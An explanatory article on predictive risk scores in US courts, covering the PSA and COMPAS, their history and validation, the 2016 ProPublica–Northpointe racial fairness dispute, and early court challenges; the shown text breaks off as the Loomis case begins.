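# Predictive tools in court decisions: how risk scores and outcome predictions have been tested, challenged and regulated

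## How a risk score is made and where it enters a case

A risk assessment instrument is a fixed procedure that turns facts about a person into a score for the chance of a future event, such as a new arrest or a missed court date. Courts and parole boards consult these scores when they decide whether to hold someone before trial, what sentence to impose and when to release a prisoner. Most of the research on the practice comes from the United States. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 counties there use risk assessment for bail and pretrial detention, and at least 27 states use it in sentencing. Researchers and companies also build a different kind of model, which forecasts how a court will rule.

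### Where a score reaches a decision-maker

A score can first enter a case within hours or days of the arrest, when a judge decides whether the defendant goes home, must post bail or stays in jail. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes this step in four Utah counties where the researchers ran an experiment with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA is a published instrument with nine factors, and the foundation Arnold Ventures paid researchers to build it. The judges held no hearing. They logged into an online system and read the charges, a sworn statement of a paragraph or two (almost always from the arresting officer) and whatever criminal record they chose to look up. In cases the experimenters had selected, the file also included the PSA report, which gave the scores, the nine inputs, the past events behind those inputs and a recommendation.

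Other courts hold a hearing at this stage, where the judge may also hear from the prosecution and the defence. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which publishes the PSA's rules and guides, stresses that the judge makes the final decision either way. In most jurisdictions, according to the organisation's *Pretrial Readiness*, staff look up the nine factors in local databases. Software then adds up the points. This is easy to do on paper, but the organisation's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits that to avoid human error.

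After a conviction, an official interviews the defendant and writes a presentence report for the judge. In Michigan this interview includes COMPAS, a commercial product made by Northpointe (now Equivant). Its risk scales estimate the likelihood of an arrest for a violent or a non-violent felony within three years, according to the Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017). The department first tried adding COMPAS results to the reports in Kalamazoo County, in almost 350 cases by August 2016. Those results concerned the defendants' needs, such as drug treatment or schooling. The two judges who took part wrote that the information had not changed their sentences but had helped them fit the terms of probation to the person.

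At a parole hearing, a board makes the decision. Michigan uses a separate version of COMPAS, called COMPAS Reentry, to score prisoners who may soon return to the community. The results inform both the parole decision and the level of supervision after release. By the time *The Future of Parole in America* was published in 2017, most US parole authorities had adopted guidelines, structured decision instruments or risk assessment tools.

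### From parole tables to software

The method began with parole. In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, studied the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) describes his procedure. Burgess sorted the men by 21 items, including type of offence, number of associates and nationality. If a category had a lower rate of parole violation than the whole group, he gave each man in it one point. He then added up each man's points and calculated how often men with similar totals had broken parole.

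Burgess's published table covers 1,000 men. Parole violation rates ranged from 1.5% among the 68 men with 16 points or more to 76% among the 25 with four points or fewer. But the largest group, 287 men with seven to nine points, had a violation rate of 44%, which gives a parole board little help in deciding whether to release someone. The table implies 285 violators, so predicting success for everyone would have produced 285 errors. Predicting failure for the two lowest-scoring groups, the only ones in which most men failed, would have cut the errors to 243, a reduction of about 15%. In 1949, Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan calculated the same kind of reduction for 22 published tables and found a similar average of 16%.

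Illinois introduced Burgess's instrument in 1933 and for decades was the only state to use one. Stevenson and Cox trace it to eugenic criminology, which held that a class of people born defective commits most crime. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and his items included race or nationality, "mental age" and "social types" such as the hobo and the ne'er-do-well. Stevenson and Cox acknowledge that they have mostly indirect evidence that the instrument was meant to separate born criminals from normal people, since early authors rarely stated that purpose. They don't think these origins condemn today's tools, but they worry that the label "high risk" may still suggest a fixed criminal type when the risk may come from a person's circumstances.

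The best-known defence of the statistical approach is *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. It gathered about twenty studies that compared forecasts by formula with forecasts by trained professionals, including work on Burgess's parolees. In nearly all of them the formula did at least as well. Later reviews reached similar conclusions, and vendors of risk instruments still cite them. But Meehl's comparison covered many fields, and a result about clinicians in general does not show how a bail judge compares with a particular score.

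Bail decisions came next. In 1960 the philanthropist Louis Schweitzer learned that New York's jails were full of people who could not afford bail, and he hired a staff to investigate. They found that judges could release defendants on just a promise to return but did so in less than 1% of cases, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Status Report* (1991). In October 1961 Vera launched the Manhattan Bail Project, which sent interviewers to ask defendants about their families and jobs. Staff checked the answers with third parties, turned them into a numerical score and gave the judge a recommendation. The Vera Institute of Justice's *A Short History of Vera's Work on the Judicial Process* (2003) reports that people released on their promise were twice as likely to appear in court as people released on bail. Some difference was to be expected, because the project had selected defendants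 with strong local ties. Still, the finding helped bring about the federal Bail Reform Act of 1966, and New York City still scores defendants this way. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Updated Release Assessment* describes a scale on which each person starts with 25 points and loses some for each of eight factors.

The sentencing and probation tools have different origins. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised, which came into use in the 1990s, grew out of clinical psychology and criminology and is now among the most widely used instruments in the world. Its designers offered it as a systematic alternative to a professional's unaided judgement. COMPAS, which dates from 1998, is the same kind of tool. It measures needs as well as risk, so that agencies can use it to plan treatment and supervision. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) lists 41 scales, from which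 each agency chooses. The full questionnaire has 137 items, but the company, later renamed equivant, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the great majority measure needs and are not used in the risk scores.

A COMPAS risk score starts as a weighted sum of the inputs. The software then ranks it against a norm group, a sample of people already in the criminal justice system, and reports a decile from 1 to 10. For example, a raw score of 0.3 for general recidivism falls in the eighth decile of the composite norm group of 7,381 people, which the guide labels "high". A person in that decile scored above roughly 70% of the norm group, but the decile is not a probability of rearrest. Northpointe also cautions that if the norm group were very violent, a low decile for violence would not necessarily indicate low risk.

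The Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed the PSA in 2013 and, unlike Northpointe, published the whole formula. The foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) describes a database of 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, from which researchers chose the nine factors that best predicted problems before trial, none of which is race, ethnicity or geography. Earlier pretrial tools had mostly used records from a single county. Even those built on several counties combined the risk of a new arrest and the risk of a missed court date into one score, according to the foundation's *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*. The PSA scores the two risks separately, which matters because a text message reminder may prevent a missed court date but will do little to prevent a burglary.

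Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and concluded that most deployed instruments rest on classical statistics, although people often describe them as artificial intelligence. The PSA's weights appear to come from a logistic regression (a standard method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome), rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easy. The only deployed system they could find that uses more complex machine learning is the Pennsylvania parole board's random forest, which builds many decision trees on different samples of the data and pools their predictions. Such methods are useful when there are intricate patterns to find in images, sound or text, but a criminal record can be reduced to a few numbers. In simulations, the complex methods have outperformed the simple ones only some of the time, and they are harder to explain to a defendant.

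### A worked example

Suppose a 21-year-old is arrested for a non-violent offence. He has another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanour conviction that brought no jail sentence, and he missed one court date last year. The PSA gives separate results for failure to appear, a new arrest of any kind and a new arrest for violence. These are his points under the weights in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

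| Fact | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not used | 2 | not used |
| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| Total points (maximum) | 4 (7) | 7 (13) | 2 (7) |
| Reported result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no flag |

The last row comes from conversion tables. Three or four points for failure to appear become a 4 on the six-point scale, and seven or eight points for a new arrest become a 5. For violence, the report shows only a yes-or-no flag, which requires four points.

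Each jurisdiction writes its own decision-making framework, a table that turns the scores into a recommendation on release, bail or supervision. (The PSA's current guides call it a release conditions matrix.) In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, scores of 4 for failure to appear and 5 for new arrest give Risk Level 4 out of 5. Arizona's 2015 table (Laura and John Arnold Foundation, 2015) uses the sum of the two scores. The recommendation is release on the defendant's own promise for a total of 2 to 5, and release with conditions for 6 to 8. Our defendant's total of 9 falls in the top category, "If Released, Maximum Conditions Recommended".

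Small changes in the facts show which factors count most. If the man were 23 instead of 21, his new-arrest score would fall from 5 to 4. New Orleans would still put him at Level 4, while Arizona would move him down to release with conditions. If he were 21 but prosecutors had dropped the pending charge, his new-arrest score would fall to 3, and he would drop a category in both places. The unproven pending charge therefore counts for more than his age and three times as much as his conviction. If the facts were otherwise unchanged but the new charge were violent, he would reach four points on the third scale, and the resulting flag would raise him to Level 5 in New Orleans.

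The weights are the same everywhere, but the recommendation depends on local choices about how much risk to accept. Those are policy choices that cannot be derived from rearrest data.

### Measuring whether a score predicts

Researchers test an instrument by following people who have already been scored and released, then comparing the scores with what happened. The figures below are invented and describe 1,000 released defendants whom a tool has sorted into three groups.

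| Rating | Released | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Share rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| Medium | 300 | 60 | 240 | 20% |
| High | 200 | 90 | 110 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 20% |

The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the predicted outcome, here 20%. The positive predictive value is the share of people rated high risk who had that outcome, here 90 out of 200, or 45%. Most people in the high-risk group were therefore not rearrested, which is common when the base rate is low.

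The two error rates group people by outcome instead of by rating. The false positive rate is the share rated high risk among people who were *not* rearrested, 110 out of 800 or about 14%. The false negative rate is the share *not* rated high risk among people who were rearrested, 110 out of 200 or 55%. Both depend on the threshold for high risk. If a court treated the medium group as high risk too, the false negative rate would fall to 25%, but the false positive rate would rise to 44%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the choice of threshold is normative, since it comes down to how many people one would needlessly hold to prevent one more arrest. Researchers can also calculate all these rates separately for black and white defendants, which is how the 2016 dispute over COMPAS began.

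Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is a poor guide to how well a tool works. With the cutoff at "high", the tool in the table makes correct predictions for 780 out of 1,000 people, but a tool that rated nobody high risk would do so for 800.

For this reason researchers usually report the AUC (area under the curve), which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC for the table is 0.70, which is realistic. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a 2021 review of six pretrial instruments that found values between 0.64 and 0.73.

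A tool is well calibrated if its stated risks match what happens, so that about 30% of people given a 30% risk have the outcome. The AUC does not measure this. Suppose a county adopts the tool in the table, tells its judges that "high" means 45%, and then sees rearrests halve in every group. The AUC barely moves, from 0.70 to 0.68, but the judges' figure is now twice as high as it should be. Something similar happened in Illinois. Schuessler reports that the state's 1938 parole table predicted more violations than parolees of 1939 and 1940 committed, with rates falling throughout the table. Ohlin's remedy was to update the table every year with the latest results. Even so, very few modern validation studies report calibration.

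The definition of the outcome also matters. For the PSA, a new arrest includes a citation or summons, and a failure to appear means a missed hearing after which the court issued a warrant or took a similar step. Because an arrest doesn't prove a crime and many crimes lead to no arrest, a tool trained on arrests predicts some mixture of what people do and where the police are looking.

### The people who were never released

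Everyone in the table of 1,000 had been released. Suppose judges kept another 400 people in jail, 100 of whom the tool had rated high risk. Nobody knows how many of those 100 would have been rearrested if they had been released. If the judges noticed a threat in the police report that the tool does not record, the rate could be far above 45%. If the 100 were in jail only because they could not pay their bail, the rate would be 45% or less.

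This is the selective labels problem, in which the outcome (the "label") is visible only for people whom a judge chose to release. It affects how developers build tools as well as how researchers test them. According to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), Northpointe developed its pretrial scale on 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, all of whom had been assessed and then released, most under supervision. Burgess had the same problem in 1928, because he could study only men whom the board had already paroled.

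If supervision works, some high-risk people will stay out of trouble because of it, and their scores will look wrong. Imai and colleagues argue that a conventional score estimates what happens if the court does not intervene, whereas a judge needs to know what difference bail or detention would make. Two defendants may have the same high score even though cash bail would keep only one of them out of trouble.

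### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Much of the argument about these tools mixes up three claims that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate. One is that a tool's scores predict later outcomes better than chance in the place where a court uses it. Measures like the AUC and calibration provide evidence on this claim, though selective labels limit what they can show.

A second claim is that the tool predicts better than judges do. An AUC of 0.70 doesn't support that claim unless we know how well judges would predict outcomes for the same people. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, the tool's forecast is f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age and criminal history. The judge's forecast is g(X, U, ε), where U is information that only the judge has, such as signs of remorse, and ε is noise, such as fatigue or an irrelevant detail of the defendant's manner. Judges predict better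 than the tool if U improves their forecasts more than ε worsens them, provided that they also weigh X sensibly. Whether they do is an empirical question, and selective labels make it hard to answer because the judges' own decisions determine which outcomes can be observed.

The final claim is that judges decide better when they have the score. This could be false even if the tool predicts better than every judge, because judges may ignore the score or depart from it in the wrong cases. It could also be true of a tool that predicts no better than judges overall, if it is right in the cases they tend to get wrong. The effects researchers have measured so far are modest at most. They are also hard to evaluate, because a judge may accept the forecast in full and still override the recommendation for reasons unrelated to prediction, such as deterrence or what the offence deserves.

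## The 2016 dispute over whether COMPAS was racially biased

In 2014 the US Attorney General, Eric Holder, warned that risk scores might worsen racial disparities in the courts. He asked the US Sentencing Commission to study the scores, but it did not. The news organisation ProPublica then ran its own study of the COMPAS scores that Broward County, Florida, used in pretrial release decisions. In May 2016 it concluded that they were biased against black defendants. Northpointe rejected the finding. By the end of the year researchers had shown that the two sides were relying on different definitions of fairness, and that a real tool can almost never satisfy both.

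### What ProPublica measured

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) began with two arrests for petty theft. Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old with a few juvenile misdemeanours, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter and then dropped them. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86 worth of tools. COMPAS gave Borden an 8 out of 10 and Prater a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for a warehouse burglary. Two cases picked for their contrast cannot show how common such errors are, so the claim of bias depends on the statistics.

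ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Through a public records request, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched their names and dates of birth to court records up to 1 April 2016. A check of 400 random cases found wrong matches in just under 4%. The outcome they measured was a new arrest within two years, the period given in Northpointe's guide, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. After the reporters removed people whose records they could not use or whose follow-up seemed too short, 7,214 remained.

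COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated every score of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant would be arrested again, because Northpointe wrote in its guide that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
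| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not arrested again, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have scored 5 or more. Among those who were, white defendants were much more likely to have scored low. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more, the false positive rates for black and white defendants fell to 16% and 5%, a smaller gap in percentage points but a larger ratio. In a regression that controlled for age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person was arrested again, black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to score 5 or more.

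COMPAS does not use race as an input, but other inputs differ on average between black and white defendants. In ProPublica's regression, being under 25 was among the strongest predictors of a higher score, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white defendants.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias and proposes two other tests, accuracy equity and predictive parity. Accuracy equity means that the score distinguishes people who will be arrested again from those who won't about equally well in each group. ProPublica's own figures support Northpointe on this test. The chance that the score ranked a pair of defendants correctly was 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for black defendants.

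Predictive parity means that a high-risk rating implies the same chance of a new arrest whatever the person's race. The argument for it is that a judge deciding bail cannot use a false positive rate to interpret a score, because nobody yet knows which defendants will avoid a new arrest. The judge can only ask how often people with that score are arrested again. Among people rated higher risk, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants were not arrested again, a small difference in black defendants' favour. Northpointe accused ProPublica of confusing this error rate with the false positive rate and of neglecting the difference in base rates. It also objected that counting medium scores as high risk had inflated the false positives.

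ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers the objection about the cut-off well, since the disparity persisted at the stricter cut-off. Its answers on base rates are weaker. One is the regression described above, which adjusts for new arrests. Like the false positive rate, that regression compares people who had the same outcome, so it relies on the definition of fairness that Northpointe disputes.

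The other answer was a likelihood ratio, which is the share of rearrested people who had a high score divided by the share of other people who had one. It was 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica wrongly inferred that white defendants with high scores were more likely to reoffend than black defendants with high scores. Its own table puts the rates at 59% for white defendants and 63% for black defendants. A likelihood ratio is the number by which a high score multiplies a group's starting odds, and black defendants started with higher odds. A high score therefore raised the odds by a smaller factor for black defendants, but left both groups at about the same estimated risk.

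### Why a tool cannot pass both tests

The conflict follows from the definitions. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Then pN of them will have a new arrest, and the tool rates a share 1 − FNR of those people high risk, where FNR is the false negative rate. That makes pN(1 − FNR) correct high-risk ratings. If PPV is the positive predictive value, each correct high-risk rating comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average. Dividing the wrong ratings by the (1 − p)N people who will have no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

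FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this equation to explain the Broward results. Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 30% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the groups' base rates are 50% and 30%.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
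| Of those, rated high risk (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone rated high risk (so that 60% are correct) | 583 | 350 |
| Wrongly rated high risk | 233 | 140 |
| People with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

Nobody treats the groups differently in this example. The group with more arrests has more people rated high risk, so it has more mistaken high ratings. It also has fewer people without an arrest, so a larger share of them are wrongly rated high risk.

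The equation also shows how much of the Broward gap in false positive rates comes from the base rates. If we keep the white group's predictive value and false negative rate but raise its base rate from 39% to the black group's 51%, its false positive rate rises from 23% to 38%. The black group's actual rate was 45%. The remaining difference arises because COMPAS missed a smaller share of the black defendants who had new arrests, which raises the group's false positive rate by more than its slightly higher predictive value lowers it.

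Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result without using a cut-off. Their first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group. The second is that people who will have no new arrest receive the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who will have a new arrest also receive the same average score in both groups.

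Algebra shows why these conditions conflict. Calibration requires a group's average score to equal its base rate, p. If x is the average score among people with no new arrest and y is the average among people with one, then p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1, which makes the right-hand side 0/0 and allows p to differ between groups.

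The three conditions can therefore hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool never errs. For tools with a cut-off, Chouldechova's equation also allows a tool that misses some arrests but never wrongly rates anyone high risk, since its false positive rate is zero in both groups. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. Their theorem covers any way of assigning risk estimates, including a judge's own.

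There is still some choice about which fairness test a score fails. Chouldechova calculated that lowering black defendants' false positive rate to the level for white defendants, while keeping the predictive values equal, would raise black defendants' false negative rate from 28% to about 70%. COMPAS would then miss most of the black reoffenders it now identifies. Using different cut-offs for the two groups would reduce accuracy less, but a high-risk rating would mean something different for each group. Chouldechova thought this might be the better option, at least in some cases.

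### Which measure should count

*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) distinguished at least six kinds of fairness, some of them incompatible with one another and with accuracy. Most of the argument about COMPAS, though, has been about equal error rates, equal predictive value and a single risk threshold for everyone.

The argument for equal error rates is that people who would have stayed out of trouble do not deserve a high score, and a fair system should not make that mistake twice as often for one group as for another. Chouldechova estimated the harm by imagining a rule that gives the minimum sentence to everyone rated low risk and the maximum to everyone rated high risk. Among people who will have no new arrest, the racial gap in average sentence is then the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two sentences. With Broward's rates and sentences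 of zero and 12 months, black defendants in that group would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants. Among people who do have a new arrest, they would serve about 2.4 months more. Judges need not follow a score so mechanically.

However, a false positive isn't always harmful. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman points out that if a high score led to helpful services instead of jail, black defendants would have little reason to complain of receiving too many high scores. On this view, judging whether a score is fair requires knowing what officials will do with it.

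Other philosophers who care about errors look at how a tool balances false positives against false negatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King treat a difference between groups in the ratio of these errors as evidence, on its face, that someone cares less about one of the groups. In Broward, COMPAS wrongly gave higher scores to 805 black defendants and low scores to 532, a ratio of about three to two. For white defendants the figures were 349 and 461, or about three to four. Hellman thinks such a difference suggests unfairness but cannot establish it, because the ratio depends on the base rate as well as on the weight given to each kind of mistake.

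Hellman argued in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that equal predictive value ensures a score means the same thing for each group, which bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant. The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further, arguing that calibration is the only proposed statistical measure that fairness requires. In Hedden's thought experiment, people belong to different rooms instead of different races. Hedden argues that an algorithm can be plainly fair to both rooms and still violate every criterion except calibration.

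Critics reply that grouping people by room leaves out the history that racial groups have. Lazar and Stone say that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve its accuracy for that group without making predictions unreasonably worse for others. Lily Hu argues separately that a score calibrated for black and white defendants will, unless it is perfectly accurate, be miscalibrated for some other way of dividing the same people, so it cannot mean the same thing whatever group a person belongs to.

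Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue for estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then applying the same threshold to everyone. In their simplest model, a judge should detain a defendant if the risk of a crime is at least the cost of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If the benefit is twice the cost, the threshold is 50%.

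They object to comparing error rates mainly because the rates depend on people far from the threshold. In a hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 people, everyone has a true risk of either 60% or 20%, the tool identifies each person's risk exactly, and the court detains anyone whose risk is above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 60% risk, all detained | 500 | 200 |
| People at 20% risk, all released | 500 | 800 |
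| People who would have no new arrest if released | 600 | 720 |
| Of those, detained | 200 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

The court has applied the same rule to everyone, using correct estimates, and the false positive rate is still three times as high in group A. To raise group B's rate to 33%, the court would have to detain another 200 members of group B who have only a 20% risk. That would help nobody in group A. The example seems to show that unequal false positive rates do not prove bias by themselves, and Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, likewise rejects equality of false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

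Corbett-Davies and Goel don't think calibration is enough to show that a score is fair either. A bank could score loan applicants by neighbourhood and ignore income and credit history. If black and white residents of each neighbourhood defaulted at similar rates, the scores would be calibrated by race, yet the bank could use them to turn away creditworthy applicants from poorer, mostly black areas. Equal predictive value in Broward therefore does not show that Northpointe used the best information available.

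One weakness of the single threshold is that it assumes a mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detaining a black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a white one, which could justify separate thresholds. Long similarly argues that fairness means giving equal weight to the risks and harms of error in each group, so the thresholds should differ where the harms do. A single threshold also needs risk estimates that are right for both groups, and the Broward data are not enough to establish whether COMPAS provides them.

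Some writers doubt that the impossibility results have much bearing on fairness. Green and Hu, quoted in Hellman's entry, call treating them as results about fairness itself "mistaking the map for the territory". Corbett-Davies and Goel partly agree, since they see the theorems as a conflict between flawed criteria. That seems fair about what the theorems prove, but a county that buys a tool still has to decide which disparities it will accept.

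### The mistake in ProPublica's sample

ProPublica published its data, and many researchers used them to test new definitions of fairness. Nobody drew attention to a mistake in the two-year file until three years later, when Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment. The court records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. The file still included 998 people assessed after that date, all of whom had a new arrest.

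The cause was ProPublica's rule for keeping people in the sample, which required either at least two years of records or a new arrest within two years. The rule kept someone assessed in October 2014 and arrested that December, but dropped someone assessed on the same day who had no new arrest. Barenstein removed the 998 people and recalculated the results.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
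|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

Across all defendants, the share with a new arrest falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. The positive predictive value falls from 61% to 52%, so only about half of the people with scores of 5 or more had a new arrest within two years. COMPAS looks less useful on this measure than either side had reported. (Northpointe had used the same files and missed the mistake too.)

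The false positive rates cannot change, because they involve only people with no new arrest, and Barenstein removed none of them. The false negative rates hardly change, because the 998 people removed had a similar mix of scores to the others with new arrests. ProPublica's main finding therefore holds. Northpointe's defence is slightly weaker, because the gap in predictive value, which still favours black defendants, grows from four percentage points to six. The base rates remain 13 points apart, so the mathematical conflict is as strong as before.

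### Arrests as a stand-in for crimes

A larger problem is that everyone in the dispute used arrests to measure reoffending, and arrests are an imperfect record of crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. Some people in Broward with no new arrest probably reoffended. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, fairness tests based on arrests can mislead.

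On Barenstein's corrected figures, 55% of higher-scoring black defendants and 49% of higher-scoring white defendants were arrested again. If, for illustration, police arrested 90% of the black defendants in this category who reoffended but only 75% of the white defendants who did, and arrested nobody by mistake, the true reoffending rates would be about 61% and 65%. The score would then slightly overstate black defendants' risk relative to white defendants', although the arrest figures suggest that it slightly understates it. No one knows the real detection rates in Broward, so Northpointe's evidence shows only that similar scores meant roughly similar chances of arrest, not necessarily of reoffending.

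ProPublica's error rates and the base rates depend on arrests in the same way. If the difference in base rates came entirely from policing, the two groups would actually offend at the same rate. That is one of the exceptions to the impossibility results, so a tool that predicted actual offending could in principle pass every test. The theorems would still be true, but they would no longer explain why the Broward scores had to be unequal.

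Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crimes, which researchers think are less affected by differences in policing than arrests for minor offences such as drug use. ProPublica also tested the separate COMPAS score for violence, counting only new charges for violent crimes, and found false positive rates of 38% for black defendants and 18% for white defendants. Skewed arrests for minor offences therefore cannot fully explain the disparity, though they could still affect the criminal histories used to calculate the scores.

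Better measurement would not end the disagreement, because Hellman's entry describes an argument that applies even to accurate data. If past injustice made some people more likely to offend, a court that holds them longer for that reason carries the injustice forward. Hellman considers this a reason against holding them longer, but one that other reasons can outweigh.

### Whether a score should take account of sex

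The Broward data also showed a disparity between women and men, which drew much less attention. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women rated high risk had a new arrest within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same pattern across the scale. For example, women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. Northpointe sells a version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County did not use it.

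The results of the two sides' tests are reversed when the scores are compared by sex instead of race. The overall false positive and false negative rates in the Broward records are about the same for men and women, so the scores pass the test ProPublica emphasised. They fail Northpointe's test because a given score overstates a woman's risk compared with a man's.

A judge who applied one threshold to these scores would jail some women while releasing men who were more likely to be arrested again. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a tool should use sex when doing so improves its predictions. They calculate that a court could then detain fewer people, especially women, without reducing public safety. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report research finding that tools that ignore sex can overpredict women's reoffending. Wisconsin uses separate scales for men and women, and its Supreme Court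 accepted the practice in *State v. Loomis* in 2016.

The same reasoning is harder to accept for race. At the same COMPAS rating, black defendants in Broward had somewhat more new arrests than white defendants, so a score fitted to those records with race as an input would probably raise black defendants' scores. US constitutional law treats government decisions based explicitly on race or sex as suspect, although a court may allow them for a strong enough reason. There is also a moral objection, which Hellman's entry illustrates with airport security, where everyone's bag is scanned even though passengers pose different risks. Many people think the process is fair because everyone is scanned.

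Whether accuracy can justify using a trait also depends on why arrest rates differ between groups. If women are arrested less often because they commit fewer crimes, a score that ignores sex overstates their risk. If black defendants are arrested more often partly because police watch them more closely, a score that used race would add the effects of that policing to their predicted risk.

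## Court challenges to secret or unreliable scores, from 2010

A defendant who thinks his score is wrong has to persuade a judge from his own case alone, whereas the researchers who argued over COMPAS could compare thousands of cases.

To challenge his risk score, a defendant needs the inputs, since an official may have miscounted his arrests. He also needs the weights, or he can't show that a mistake changed the result. This is easy with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), because its points are public and anyone can recalculate the score. But a correctly calculated score may still predict badly for people like him. To check that, he needs validation data, the records of what happened to earlier defendants with the same scores. He will probably also need an expert, because few lawyers can interpret a regression model.

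### Indiana allows scores but limits their use

The Indiana Supreme Court decided an early challenge in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). A trial judge in Tippecanoe County had sentenced Malenchik after considering his results on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised and on the SASSI, a screening questionnaire for substance abuse. Malenchik challenged this on appeal. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices say sentencing scores can be used*, the justices unanimously approved the practice but limited it. A judge cannot treat a score as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance (a fact that justifies a harsher or lighter sentence) or use it to set the total length of the sentence. The judge can use it to help decide how the person will serve that sentence.

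This restriction can also work against defendants. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010) summarises a companion case in which a man convicted of child molesting wanted the court to treat his relatively low score as a reason for leniency. The justices applied the rule they had just made in Malenchik's case.

The length of a sentence and the way someone serves it are less distinct than they seem. The justices thought the instruments could help a judge assess how well a defendant would respond to probation or a short prison term. For many defendants, whether they go to prison at all matters more than the nominal length of the sentence.

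### Eric Loomis's challenge to COMPAS

The best-known American ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors in La Crosse County charged Eric Loomis with five crimes, alleging he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three charges, but the plea agreement still let the judge consider them.

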